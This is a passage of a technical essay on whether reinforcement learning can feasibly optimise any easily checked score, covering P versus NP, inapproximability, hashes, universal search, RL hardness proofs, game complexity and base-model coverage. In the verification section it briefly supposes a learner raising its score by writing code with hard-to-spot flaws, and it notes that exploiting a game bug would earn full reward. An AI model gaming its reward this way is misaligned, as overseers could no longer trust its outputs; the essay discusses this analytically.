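With three variables there are eight possible clauses, since each variable can appear with or without a "not". Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight positions of the switches. Suppose the formula contains every clause except "not a or b or not c". Then all seven lamps are lit when a and c are true and b is false, and six are lit in every other position. Six out of seven is a high score, but it doesn't help the player choose which switches to flip. Larger formulas have more varied scores, so a player who keeps every flip that raises the score will make progress for a while, but will often reach a position where some lamps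 are dark and no single flip helps.

The objection is to the claim that learning is feasible. In complexity theory terms, the claim is that whenever a computer can calculate a score in polynomial time, some learning procedure reaches the highest possible score in polynomial time, including the time for all trials and policy updates.

1. Take any formula with three variables per clause and turn it into the game. Building the game and counting the lamps both take polynomial time.
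2. If the claim is true, a learner reaches the highest possible score within a time limit that one can calculate beforehand.
3. If satisfying values exist, the learner will have lit every lamp by then. If a lamp is still dark when time runs out, there are no satisfying values.
4. The learner has therefore solved SAT in polynomial time. Since all of NP reduces to SAT, P equals NP.

Anyone who believes that P and NP differ has to reject the claim in this form. Because learners make random choices, the argument strictly gives a fast randomised method for SAT, which does not by itself prove that P equals NP. But in a poll that Gasarch reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 98% of experts thought that randomness adds nothing to what polynomial-time methods can decide. If they are right, a fast randomised method for SAT would still imply that P equals NP.

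In the same poll, from 2019, 88% of 124 respondents thought that P and NP differ, up from 61% in 2002 and 83% in 2012. Among those Gasarch counted as having thought seriously about the problem, 99% thought so. These are opinions, and the field has been wrong about such things. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that everyone believed multiplying two n-digit numbers took about n² steps. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov presented that belief to his seminar as a challenge, and Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method. Later work brought the number of steps close to n.

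The argument also works in reverse for tasks where a solution is a short piece of data and the score depends only on that data. The question "Is there a solution that scores at least k and begins with these bits?" is in NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could answer it quickly, raise k until the answer became no, and then find a best solution one bit at a time. For these tasks, the claim that a feasible amount of computation is enough is therefore equivalent to P = NP.

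Even if P = NP, finding a solution might still take too long in practice, because n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial. In Gasarch's poll, 42% of those who answered thought a proof of P = NP would not have a big effect on practical computing.

### Settling for a high score

Few real tasks require a perfect score, so a defender of the claim could ask only for a good one. In the lamp game, a good score is easy to get. A clause with three variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so random values satisfy it with probability 7/8 and light 87.5% of the lamps on average. A player can guarantee at least that many by setting the switches one at a time, always choosing the position that would light more lamps on average if the remaining switches were set at random.

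Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to satisfy any fixed share of the clauses above 7/8. He showed that, for any positive ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those where no values satisfy more than a share 7/8 + ε of the clauses. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

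Suppose a learner always satisfied 88% of the clauses when a formula had satisfying values, and it were given a formula from either group, with ε set at 0.001. If it reached 88%, the formula could not be one whose best possible score is 87.6%, and if it fell short, the formula could not have satisfying values. The learner would have sorted the two groups in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Before Håstad's work, the strongest result of this kind ruled out only guarantees above about 96% of the best possible score.

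His proof starts from equations instead of clauses. Each equation involves three variables and requires either an even or an odd number of them to be true. If some set of values satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination, a standard textbook method, finds it quickly. But if the best values satisfy only 99% of the equations, always finding values that satisfy even 51% is NP-hard, although random values satisfy half on average.

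Four of the eight possible combinations of values for an equation's variables break the equation, so four clauses can replace it, each ruling out one of those combinations. Values that obey the equation satisfy all four clauses, and values that break it satisfy three. If the best values obey 99% of the equations in a system, they satisfy 99.75% of the clauses in the resulting formula. If they obey only 51% of the equations, they satisfy 87.75% of the clauses. Håstad needed a separate and more complicated construction to extend the result to formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

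Problems whose scores are equally easy to compute vary a lot in how good a score one can guarantee. If clauses have two variables instead of three, random values satisfy 75% of them on average. By the figures Håstad lists, a known polynomial-time method guarantees about 93% of the best possible score, and guaranteeing more than about 95.5% is NP-hard. So settling for a high score sometimes helps a great deal, but an easily computed score does not ensure that it will. Whether it helps also depends on what the score is for. A delivery route slightly longer than the shortest one is still useful, but a mathematical proof with one invalid step in eight does not establish its conclusion.

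### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems concern methods that must work on every formula. If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some formulas, but those may be formulas that nobody ever needs to solve. For any single satisfiable formula, there is even a trivial fast program that just prints a stored solution.

SAT solvers are the best evidence for this reply. Engineers translate questions about chip designs and software into formulas, and solvers handle many that are far too large to solve by trying every combination. The usual kind of solver assigns values to variables until it reaches a contradiction, then works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. One contradiction can therefore rule out an enormous number of other assignments. A learner that received only the number of satisfied clauses could not do this, because it requires reading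 the formula.

Paul Beame, one of Gasarch's respondents, described the solvers as remarkably successful but brittle, and said they perform poorly on some practical formulas that have short proofs. He also warned that competitions tend to drop formulas that are too hard for any solver, which makes solvers look better than they are. Wei noticed a similar selection of benchmarks in his own evidence. Of the respondents who answered whether good solvers had made the P versus NP question irrelevant, 95% said no.

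Cryptography depends on problems that are hard in typical cases. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 random-looking bits. Computing the output is quick, but cryptographers believe that finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible for practically every output, unless the original input was predictable enough to guess.

One can turn this into a game by scoring a guess on how many of its 256 output bits match the target. A random guess matches about 128. Roughly one guess in 280 matches 150 or more, but changing one bit of that guess scrambles the output, and the score falls back to around 128. A higher partial score therefore gives no hint about where the solution is.

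This game is a serious problem for Wei's verifier's law. A solution exists because somebody computed the target from an input. The answer is objective, checking takes far less than a second, a computer can check many guesses in parallel, the score has no random error, and guesses at a single problem can be ranked by score. Yet if the hash function is secure, no AI will find a solution. Wei could reply that 150 matching bits do not really make a guess better, so the score fails his low-noise condition. But then inspecting a task's verifier would not be enough to tell whether the task met the condition. One would have to know whether better-scoring attempts lead towards a solution, which is most of what a learner needs to find out.

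Hardness in typical cases is an extra assumption on top of P ≠ NP. Trevisan defines a *one-way function* as one that is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Given the output for a random input, any polynomial-time method has only a vanishing chance of finding an input that produces it. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse. Trevisan cites a result of his with Bogdanov that suggests common proof techniques cannot prove it. If they could, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on NP, would collapse. In Gasarch's poll, 85% of the people who answered that question think it does not.

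Experts are also less sure about particular problems than about P and NP. RSA encryption would be insecure if factoring large numbers were easy. Among Gasarch's experts, 62% thought factoring has no polynomial-time method and 31% thought it has one.

The reply that only worst cases are hard works for many chip designs but probably fails for hashes. This may be partly because designers of hash functions try to remove every pattern a searcher could use, while engineers build chips from parts they have to understand themselves. There is no general test for telling the two kinds of task apart beforehand.

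### Levin's universal search

Levin found one explicit algorithm that is as fast as any other for every problem with a quick verifier, up to a constant factor. He stated this in his 1973 paper on NP-completeness but, according to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), gave no indication of how to do it. Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the result too abstract and was more interested in the reductions.

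The algorithm searches through programs instead of solutions. It uses a programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no program is the beginning of another. In round k, it runs every program of length l ≤ k bits for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps, so each extra bit halves the number of steps a program gets. The verifier checks every output, and the time this takes counts towards the program's steps. The algorithm stops as soon as an output passes.

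Because no program is the beginning of another, the shares of time add up to at most one, and round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps. A program of l bits that finds and checks a solution in t steps succeeds by the first round in which 2ᵏ⁻ˡ is at least t. The rounds up to and including that one take at most about 4 × 2ˡ × t steps in total, ignoring the cost of switching between programs. Levin describes this as searching for solutions in order of the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time.

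The factor 2ˡ counts as a constant because the length of a program does not change with the size of the problem. *the best algorithm ever* (2023) gives the example that if any program factors numbers in polynomial time, universal search does too. By the same reasoning, if P equals NP, we already have an algorithm that finds satisfying values in polynomial time whenever they exist, though we don't know which of the programs it runs is the fast one. Donald Knuth, another of Gasarch's respondents, stressed that P versus NP is about whether a fast algorithm exists, and that proving one exists need not tell anyone how to use it.

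Universal search does not refute the objection, because it is only as fast as the best method, and if P and NP differ, every method takes more than polynomial time on some satisfiable formulas. If a formula has no satisfying values, the search never stops.

In practice, the constant factor makes the search useless. Trevisan remarks that the search may be extremely slow even when a program of about 10 bytes solves the problem quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, which gives a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the short program takes one second, the search could take around 38 million billion years. A program of a thousand bytes raises the factor to about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

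Trevisan proves that a better schedule cannot fix this unless P equals NP. For any satisfiable formula, there is a program about as long as the formula that contains the satisfying values and prints them at once. If universal search were slower than each program by only a polynomial in the program's length, it would find satisfying values for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

Hutter's later variant, in *The fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems*, reduces the factor to 5 by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness. But it also adds a constant term to the running time, which Trevisan describes as exponential in the length of the program and of its proof.

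Levin himself doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so we must have a quite efficient and quite universal method of guessing. He asks whether there is an algorithm for an NP-complete search problem that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of cases. Every wasted bit in the description of a program doubles the search time, so a practical version would need a language in which useful ideas are very short. Perhaps brains have such a language, since people largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, though Levin calls this just a feeling. The proof of Fermat's theorem also took more than 350 years and, as Levin acknowledges about such achievements in general, the work of many minds, so it is not strong evidence that human guessing is fast.

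### When checking is the harder part

The P versus NP objection assumes that solutions are easy to check. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this assumption is often unjustified. NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He says people who have thought a lot about P and NP can therefore conclude that checking is easier than producing only for such problems, though they tend to believe it in general.

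His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm for checking whether a program halts gives the right answer for every program.

Several commenters replied that the producer in this example can choose one convenient program, while the checker must handle any program. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the person asking can demand a taller one, and anyone can make a twelve-inch pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so.

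Others thought the producer should supply evidence along with the product. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recognise the result as a product of exactly two primes. If the producer also supplies the primes, checking becomes easy.

In reinforcement learning, sending work back means giving zero reward to anything the verifier can't confirm. A verifier could accept only programs without loops or recursion, all of which halt. A learner would then reliably produce programs that halt, but it would never write a useful program that needs a loop. A more permissive verifier could accept any program that came with a proof that it halts. The learner would then have to find proofs, and finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, so the original objection applies again. The commenters' reply therefore keeps the verifier workable, but it either narrows the task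 or makes the search harder.

The discussion then turned to claims that cover all possible cases. Someone defending Wentworth's argument said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers may miss mistakes, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The commenter with the sand pile conceded that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But once someone claims to have found a specific weakness, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by watching the attack succeed. AI systems could therefore help people check software by looking for weaknesses.

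This is a good answer for finding flaws, but it doesn't give a score for having none. Another participant objected that repeatedly finding and fixing flaws never establishes that none are left. If code scores higher when testers find fewer flaws, a learner can raise its score by writing secure code or by writing code whose flaws are hard to spot. How often the second would work is an empirical question. The defender argued that people would usually fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. The sand-pile commenter answered that one can still look for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to notice. This commenter had looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden flaws, and found that laypeople could recognise the flaws quickly once someone pointed them out.

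In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that Paul Christiano considers verifying solutions generally easy, which is a stronger claim than that verifying is easier than producing them. Reinforcement learning depends on the stronger claim. A check that takes an expert a week may be much less work than the year-long project it evaluates. But DeepSeek's training run, with 64 answers to each of 144,000 questions, required about 9.2 million scores, which at a week each would take roughly 177,000 years of expert work.

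## Proofs that games and reinforcement learning can be intractable

The lamp game is a SAT formula presented as a game, so a defender of the claim could reply that the tasks people care about are more orderly. Some theorists have tested this reply by asking whether a learner given a lot of helpful structure must learn fast. Others have analyzed games that people play, such as Super Mario Bros. and Go, to work out how hard they become as levels and boards grow.

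### States, actions and values

Theorists usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for the next state and the reward. Both rules may involve chance, but they depend only on the current state and action. In the room game, a state is the figure's square and the number on the clock. The *horizon* H is the largest number of steps in a trial.

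The *value* of a state under a policy is the average total reward the policy collects from that state onwards. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy can reach from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest value it can reach if it must take action a first. A player who knows Q* can play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest Q*(s, a).

If there are few states, V* is easy to compute. The room game has 100 squares and 51 clock readings, so 5,100 states. A program can fill in the values for a clock at zero, use those to get the values for a clock at one, and continue up to 50. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that such methods take time polynomial in the number of states, but a lamp game with 300 switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

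Programs for large games therefore estimate values from features of the state. Chess players do this when they count a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. In the simplest version, V* is *linear*, which means that

V*(s) = θ₁ψ₁(s) + θ₂ψ₂(s) + … + θ_dψ_d(s)

where the learner can compute the d features ψ for any state but doesn't know the weights θ. It then has only d numbers to find, however many states there are. Earlier work had proved that if V* and Q* are both linear in known features, the number of samples a learner needs is polynomial in d and does not depend on the number of states.

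### Few samples and a lot of computing

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that, unless NP = RP, some reinforcement learning problems can be solved with few samples but not reliably by any randomised polynomial-time algorithm. This holds even when each action has a fixed effect, there are only two or three actions, the optimal value functions V* and Q* are linear in known features, and a policy only has to come within ¼ of the best possible average reward.

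RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time method always answers no when the true answer is no, and answers yes at least half the time when the true answer is yes. Repeating the method makes the chance of missing a yes as small as one wants. RP contains P and lies inside NP. Most experts think randomness adds no power here, so that RP equals P, which would make NP = RP as unlikely as P = NP.

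The proof turns a formula with v variables and at most one solution into a game. All variables start as false. At each state, the player has three actions, one to flip each variable in the first clause that the current values violate. If a solution exists, at least one of these flips sets a variable to its value in the solution, because the solution satisfies the clause and the current values don't, so they must differ on at least one of its variables. A player who always chose such a flip would reach the solution in at most v moves.

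For example, the only solution to the three-variable formula from the lamp game has a and c true and b false. The starting values are all false, which violates "a or b or c". Flipping a or c moves the player one step closer to the solution and flipping b moves them one step further away, but the screen doesn't show which flips help.

The player gets a reward only on reaching the solution or running out of moves. The reward is 1 with probability

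g = (1 − (l + D)/(H + v))ʳ

and 0 otherwise. Here l is the number of moves made, D is the number of variables that differ from the solution, r is a whole number chosen in the proof, and H = vʳ. With three variables and r = 2, the horizon is nine moves. Solving the formula in two moves pays with probability (10/12)², or about 0.69. Flipping b first costs two extra moves and lowers this to (8/12)², or about 0.44. After nine moves without success, at least one variable is still wrong, so the probability is at most (2/12)², or about 0.03.

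Under the best play, each move adds one to l and takes one from D. The sum l + D stays the same, so V* in any state is g. V* is also linear. If true is written as +1 and false as −1, D is a weighted sum of the solution's values, and multiplying out the power r gives a weighted sum of products of those values. In the example, the learner needs seven weights: a constant, the three values of the solution, and the three products of two of them. With 100 variables and r = 2, it would need 5,051 weights, although the variables can take about 10³⁰ combinations of values.

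A fast learner for such games would give a fast method for SAT:

1. Suppose a learner finds a good policy in about d^q steps. Set r = 8q and build the game from the formula.
2. Run the learner on a simulation. The formula is enough to simulate everything except the payouts for running out of moves, which depend on the unknown solution. The simulation always pays zero there.
3. The learner will almost certainly behave as it would in the real game. For q = 1 and 100 variables, the proof allows it at most 10³² steps, and a failed trial in the real game pays with a probability of at most 10⁻¹¹².
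4. A good policy has to end at the solution, because failed trials earn practically nothing. If the learner's policy does not end there, answer that the formula has no solution.

This covers only formulas with at most one solution, because D requires a single target. But the Valiant–Vazirani theorem gives a randomised reduction from ordinary SAT to this special case, so a fast learner would imply NP = RP.

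A learner with unlimited computing power that knows how the game works would need very few trials. Each state reveals a violated clause, because the learner sees which variables it may flip and their current values. The learner keeps a list of these clauses, works out values that satisfy all of them, and flips variables towards those values. Whenever it sees a clause already on the list, at least one of the allowed flips moves it closer, so it either reaches those values or finds a new clause. If it reaches them without winning, the clause it sees there must be new. A formula with m clauses therefore takes at most m + 1 trials. But finding values that satisfy the whole list is itself SAT, so the learner still has to do the hard computation between trials.

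The same caution applies to other results about how many samples learning requires. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating such bounds as targets and assessing the required computation separately. For neural networks, the usual training method often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

### What the later proofs change

The difficulty of the 2022 game depends on its random rewards. If a failed trial gave a reward of exactly g, instead of a reward of 1 with probability g, the player could calculate D from it. The player could then compare D before and after flipping a variable to see whether the flip was right. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that without random rewards, the problem takes only about d × H steps.

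Their 2023 paper reaches a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any randomised method for SAT with three variables per clause needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even with this assumption, the 2022 proof gave a bound that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, because after that many trials failed attempts in the old game occasionally earn a reward, and these rewards contain information about the solution. The new game has rounds in which the player must keep flipping variables from violated clauses, which makes rewards for failure exponentially rare.

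The new lower bound on the time is exponential in roughly the fourth root of the smaller of d and H. The best known methods take time exponential in the smaller of d and √H, so the problem is feasible if either number stays small. Such bounds describe how the time grows, and they don't rule out much at a particular size. For example, if the smaller of d and H is 10,000, its fourth root is 10, and e¹⁰ is only about 22,000.

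Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, give the learner more help. Values are linear for every policy in a large specified set, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. In their game, the player sets the variables of a logical formula to true or false, one at a time, and at the end earns the fraction of clauses satisfied. Their small example has three variables, 15 states, and two clauses, "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Six of the eight complete paths satisfy both clauses and earn 1, while false-true-false and true-false-true satisfy only one clause each and earn ½.

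Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the set is NP-hard, by Håstad's result on satisfying a large share of clauses. This proof needs only P ≠ NP. The reward also has no noise and is quick to compute from the formula, so this game fits the claim about scores better than the 2022 game does. Karimi and Tan prove an exponential bound for a second set, whose policies choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities, but that proof needs the stronger hypothesis.

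Adding enough structure can make learning efficient. If values are linear for every policy, efficient methods exist for learners that can start a simulator in any state. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) adds an efficient method for tasks in which actions have fixed effects. So a compact description of good play may not make learning feasible, and theorists need a separate proof for each kind.

### Hidden state

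In all these games the player sees the complete state, but a robot doesn't see what is inside a closed box, and a card player doesn't see the other players' hands.

Hiding the state can make even a small MDP hard. Suppose a game picks one clause of a formula at random, and the player then sets the variables one after another, scoring 1 if the chosen clause holds. With 1,000 clauses and 300 variables, the game needs only about 600,000 states to record the clause, the player's progress, and whether the clause holds yet. A player who can see the clause wins every time by making one part of it true. If the game shows the player nothing, the player can only follow a fixed list of settings, and the chance of winning is the share of clauses that list satisfies. Winning every time then requires settings that satisfy the whole formula.

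Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy is NP-complete when the player observes nothing. When the player observes part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. Partial observation is harder than none because the best action can depend on everything the player has seen. With two possible observations per step, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) histories after 50 steps, and a policy may need a different action for each.

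They also showed that for some of these problems, probably no policy that runs in polynomial time and memory is optimal, even if its designers had unlimited time to compute it in advance. A trained network is such a policy, so more training cannot make it optimal if no network of a practical size is.

Without a finite horizon, the question of whether a good enough policy exists can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits Madani and colleagues (1999) with proving this under the main ways of adding up rewards. If later rewards count for less by a fixed factor, a finite plan can still come arbitrarily close to the best total, but whether some policy reaches an exact threshold is undecidable.

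Anyone can nevertheless score a given policy by running it. In the hidden-clause game, 10,000 trials will usually give its chance of winning to within one percentage point. Calculating the exact expected reward is much harder. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that this problem is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, even when the policy is small. In practice learners use estimates, which are good enough to compare two policies unless they are almost equally good.

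### Super Mario Bros.

Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues (2012) proved in *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* that deciding whether Mario can reach the end of a level is NP-hard. They allowed levels of unlimited size, because a fixed level is a single case and a complexity result needs cases of growing size. They left the other rules as the designers intended.

The Mario level encodes another SAT formula. Mario first comes to a series of forks, one for each variable, and at each fork he takes either the "true" or the "false" path. Each path leads past the clauses that the choice satisfies, and Mario can unlock them as he passes. Special crossings prevent him from switching between paths. The last corridor runs through all the clauses, and he can get through only if he has unlocked every one.

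Demaine, Viglietta and Williams (2016), in *Super Mario Bros. Is Harder/Easier than We Thought*, strengthened the result to PSPACE-completeness by using the positions of monsters as memory. But both proofs assume either that the game keeps track of what happens off screen or that the screen is as large as the level. The original game discards almost everything that leaves a screen of 16 by 16 tiles. The number of possible situations therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the level, and a program can map them all and search for the shortest route to the flagpole, much as in the room game.

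The difficulty also depends on how a level is written down. If a file can describe a long row of coins by giving its length in digits, finishing a sequence of levels becomes NP-hard again. Mario then has to choose which coins are worth his limited time, which is as hard as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack. This version is only weakly NP-hard because a known method is fast when the numbers are small.

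Some later Mario games are undecidable if there is no limit on time or on the number of enemies. *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) shows that a designer can build a working computer inside a level of *New Super Mario Bros.*, storing each number as that many enemies. Trying every sequence of button presses will eventually finish any level that Mario can finish. But no algorithm can always recognise the impossible levels, so someone running the search can't always know whether to keep waiting.

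### Go

Theorists studying Go let the board grow beyond 19 by 19 and ask whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) reviews the known results. Robson proved in the 1980s that the problem is EXP-complete under Japanese rules. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and it has been proved larger than P. So no polynomial-time method exists for this version of Go, even if P equals NP. Generalised chess is also EXP-complete, unless the game is drawn after a polynomial number of moves without progress, in which case it is PSPACE-complete.

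The Chinese rules of Go forbid any earlier position from recurring. This keeps games from going on forever, but it can make perfect play harder to compute because a player has to consider the whole history of the game. Bläser and Czerner proved that the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, if the input includes a small circuit that recognises earlier positions. It has been an open question for more than 40 years whether the problem is equally hard when the input is only the position on the board.

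A program can quickly score a finished game of Go, but the score doesn't show whether the winner played perfectly. A proof of perfect play has to include an answer to every possible reply by the opponent. In SAT, by contrast, anyone who finds an assignment that satisfies every clause can tell at once that no better result is possible. When people say that a machine has learned Go, they mean that it beats strong opponents.

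### Why programs play these games well

AlphaZero beats the best human players at Go without contradicting any of the proofs. A hardness proof concerns how the work grows over all positions as the board gets larger, so it doesn't show how much work the usual 19-by-19 board requires. A table of the best move in every position on that board would be finite, though far too large to build.

The hard cases are also unusual. The Mario proofs use levels designed to encode formulas, while Nintendo designed its levels for children to finish. An ordinary level gives a player frequent signs of progress, and a mistake rarely makes it unwinnable ten screens later. Even the easy result about Mario is a poor guide to how programs play. Its count of possible situations includes every value of a seven-byte random number register, about 7 × 10¹⁶ values, and no trained player goes through them all.

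To beat people, a program only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than they do, so it could be world champion and still lose every game to a perfect player. Nobody knows the result of perfect play on a full-sized Go board, so nobody can say how far the best programs are from it.

Real games can also have bugs that the idealised versions leave out. Aloupis and colleagues mention a player who finished *Super Mario World* in under three minutes with apparently senseless moves that made the game register a win. A learning algorithm scored by the real program would receive full reward for the same moves.

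These replies defend the claim for particular games, but not as a general rule about anything with a score. Learning succeeds in those games because of easy levels and fallible opponents, which can't be inferred from the score.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, seems to rule out general learning. Under the theorem, any two search methods that never try the same candidate solution twice do equally well on average across all possible ways of scoring a finite set of candidates.

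For example, if four candidates each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible combinations of scores. For 12 of these combinations, any method that tries two candidates will find one that scores 1. Choosing the second candidate cleverly doesn't help because, over all 16 combinations, the first score gives no information about the others.

The theorem's average is unrealistic because it is taken almost entirely over lists of random scores that nobody could write down as a rule or would want a machine to optimise. Suppose there are 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, and each scores 0 or 1. There are then 2 to the power 2³⁰ possible scoring rules. Programs of up to a million bits can compute fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ of them, which is less than one rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

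The theorem still implies that every learner must favour some patterns over others. Levin's universal search, for instance, favours short programs, and neural networks have their own biases. A task with a very simple rule can still be a poor fit for neural networks.

### Parity

Suppose a screen shows 100 random bits, each 0 or 1. The game has secretly chosen some of the positions, and the player must say whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, a rule called a *parity function*. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with no noise or delay.

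A player whose set of positions is wrong by just one does no better than guessing. If the hidden positions are the first and third, and the player counts the first, second and third, the answers agree only when the second bit is 0, which is half the time. Any other wrong set of positions also matches the correct answer exactly 50% of the time.

For a policy with adjustable parameters, let χ(x) be +1 if the right answer for the bits x is "odd" and −1 if it is "even". Let m(x) be the policy's probability of answering "odd" minus its probability of answering "even". The average reward J and its gradient are then

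J = ½ + ½ E[χ(x) m(x)]

∇J = ½ E[χ(x) ∇m(x)]

The gradient is therefore a correlation between χ and ∇m, which measures how the policy's answers change with its parameters. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible hidden sets, and the parity functions of any two are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. A generalisation of Pythagoras' theorem then implies that the squared correlations of ∇m with all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to the average squared length of ∇m. The squared correlation for a typical hidden set is only 1/2ⁿ of that total, so the gradient is smaller than the typical length of ∇m by a factor of about 2^(n/2).

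For 100 bits the factor is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which brings the gradient close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. A learner that estimates the gradient from trials would need around 2¹⁰⁰ trials to distinguish it from the variation between them.

Yet the task is easy for Gaussian elimination. Each trial reveals the right answer, even if the player was wrong, and so gives one odd-or-even equation about which positions belong to the hidden set. After about 110 trials, Gaussian elimination will almost certainly find the set in a fraction of a second. The parity game therefore counts against a claim about gradient methods, but not against the claim that some feasible procedure exists.

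The calculation averages over all hidden sets, and some sets are much easier to learn. If the player knows that the set contains three of the 100 positions, only 161,700 sets are possible, and a program can test all of them. Asking the player for the running answer after each bit and scoring every reply would also help, because the player could then learn one position at a time, as with the lock that counts correct presses.

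*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks tasks by the quality of their feedback. The top level contains tasks where a computer can check every output immediately and with certainty, and Zhao expects larger models to make predictable progress on them. The parity game and the lamp game both meet this condition. Zhao does distinguish what a machine can compute from what it can learn, and gives cryptographic functions as an example of the difference. But the ranking, like Wei's law, leaves out whether better scores lead towards a solution.

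## How much the starting model must already know

A learner that starts from random guesses gets almost nowhere on the parity game or the all-or-nothing lock, but language models don't start from random guesses. Suppose an answer to a mathematics problem is 500 tokens long and each token is one of 100,000. There are 10²⁵⁰⁰ such strings, so picking tokens at random would never produce a correct solution. Yet before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters, correctly answered 34.5% of the problems in the MATH500 collection on a single attempt (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). The model has learned from ordinary text which strings look like solutions, so reinforcement learning only has to search among those.

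Reinforcement learning starts from a *base model*, whose *coverage* is how much probability it already gives to good answers. If coverage determines how long the search for a good answer takes, then the base model limits how useful a score can be.

### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage with a single number, the coverage coefficient:

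C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over all questions x and answers y

The base model gives answer y to question x with probability π₀(y|x), and the best policy gives it with probability π*(y|x). The best policy has the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A small β lets the policy move far from the base model.

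If answers score either 1 or 0, and the base model answers a question correctly with probability s, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor:

e^(1/β) / (1 − s + s·e^(1/β))

This factor is at most 1/s. The coefficient therefore reflects the model's success rate on the question where it succeeds least often. One very hard question can make the coefficient enormous, even if the model does well on all the others.

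Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and β is 0.036, small enough that the best policy solves it practically every time. The coefficient is then one million. Someone who samples from the base model needs a million attempts on average to see one success, and has a 37% chance of seeing none in the first million. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, that average is a billion tokens for one correct solution. An ordinary 20-step problem can produce such a ratio. If the base model picks the right step half the time, it succeeds about once in 2²⁰ attempts, or 1.05 million. For a problem that the model solves one time in eight, the coefficient is at most 8.

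### Few scores, many samples

Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: how many answers the verifier scores, and how many answers the model generates. These can differ a lot, because a learner can throw an answer away without sending it to the verifier. The results depend on several assumptions:

- The learner obtains answers only by sampling, either from the base model or from adjusted versions of it.
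- An adjusted version multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(v/β), where v is a weighted sum of d features of the answer, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training only the last layer of a neural network is roughly like this.
- Some choice of the d weights gives exactly the best policy.
- Scores and weights stay within known limits, and the learner sees the features of every answer it samples.

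The difference in score between two answers is therefore a weighted sum of the differences in their features. This lets the learner use each score to learn about answers it has never seen, so a few scores can be enough even when coverage is terrible. XPO, a method from 2024, needs about d²/ε² scores to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 scores, regardless of the coverage coefficient. But nobody knows how to carry out XPO's optimisation step in polynomial time. A simpler method, which samples from its current policy and updates on the results, is easy to run but in the worst case needs about as many scores as the coverage coefficient.

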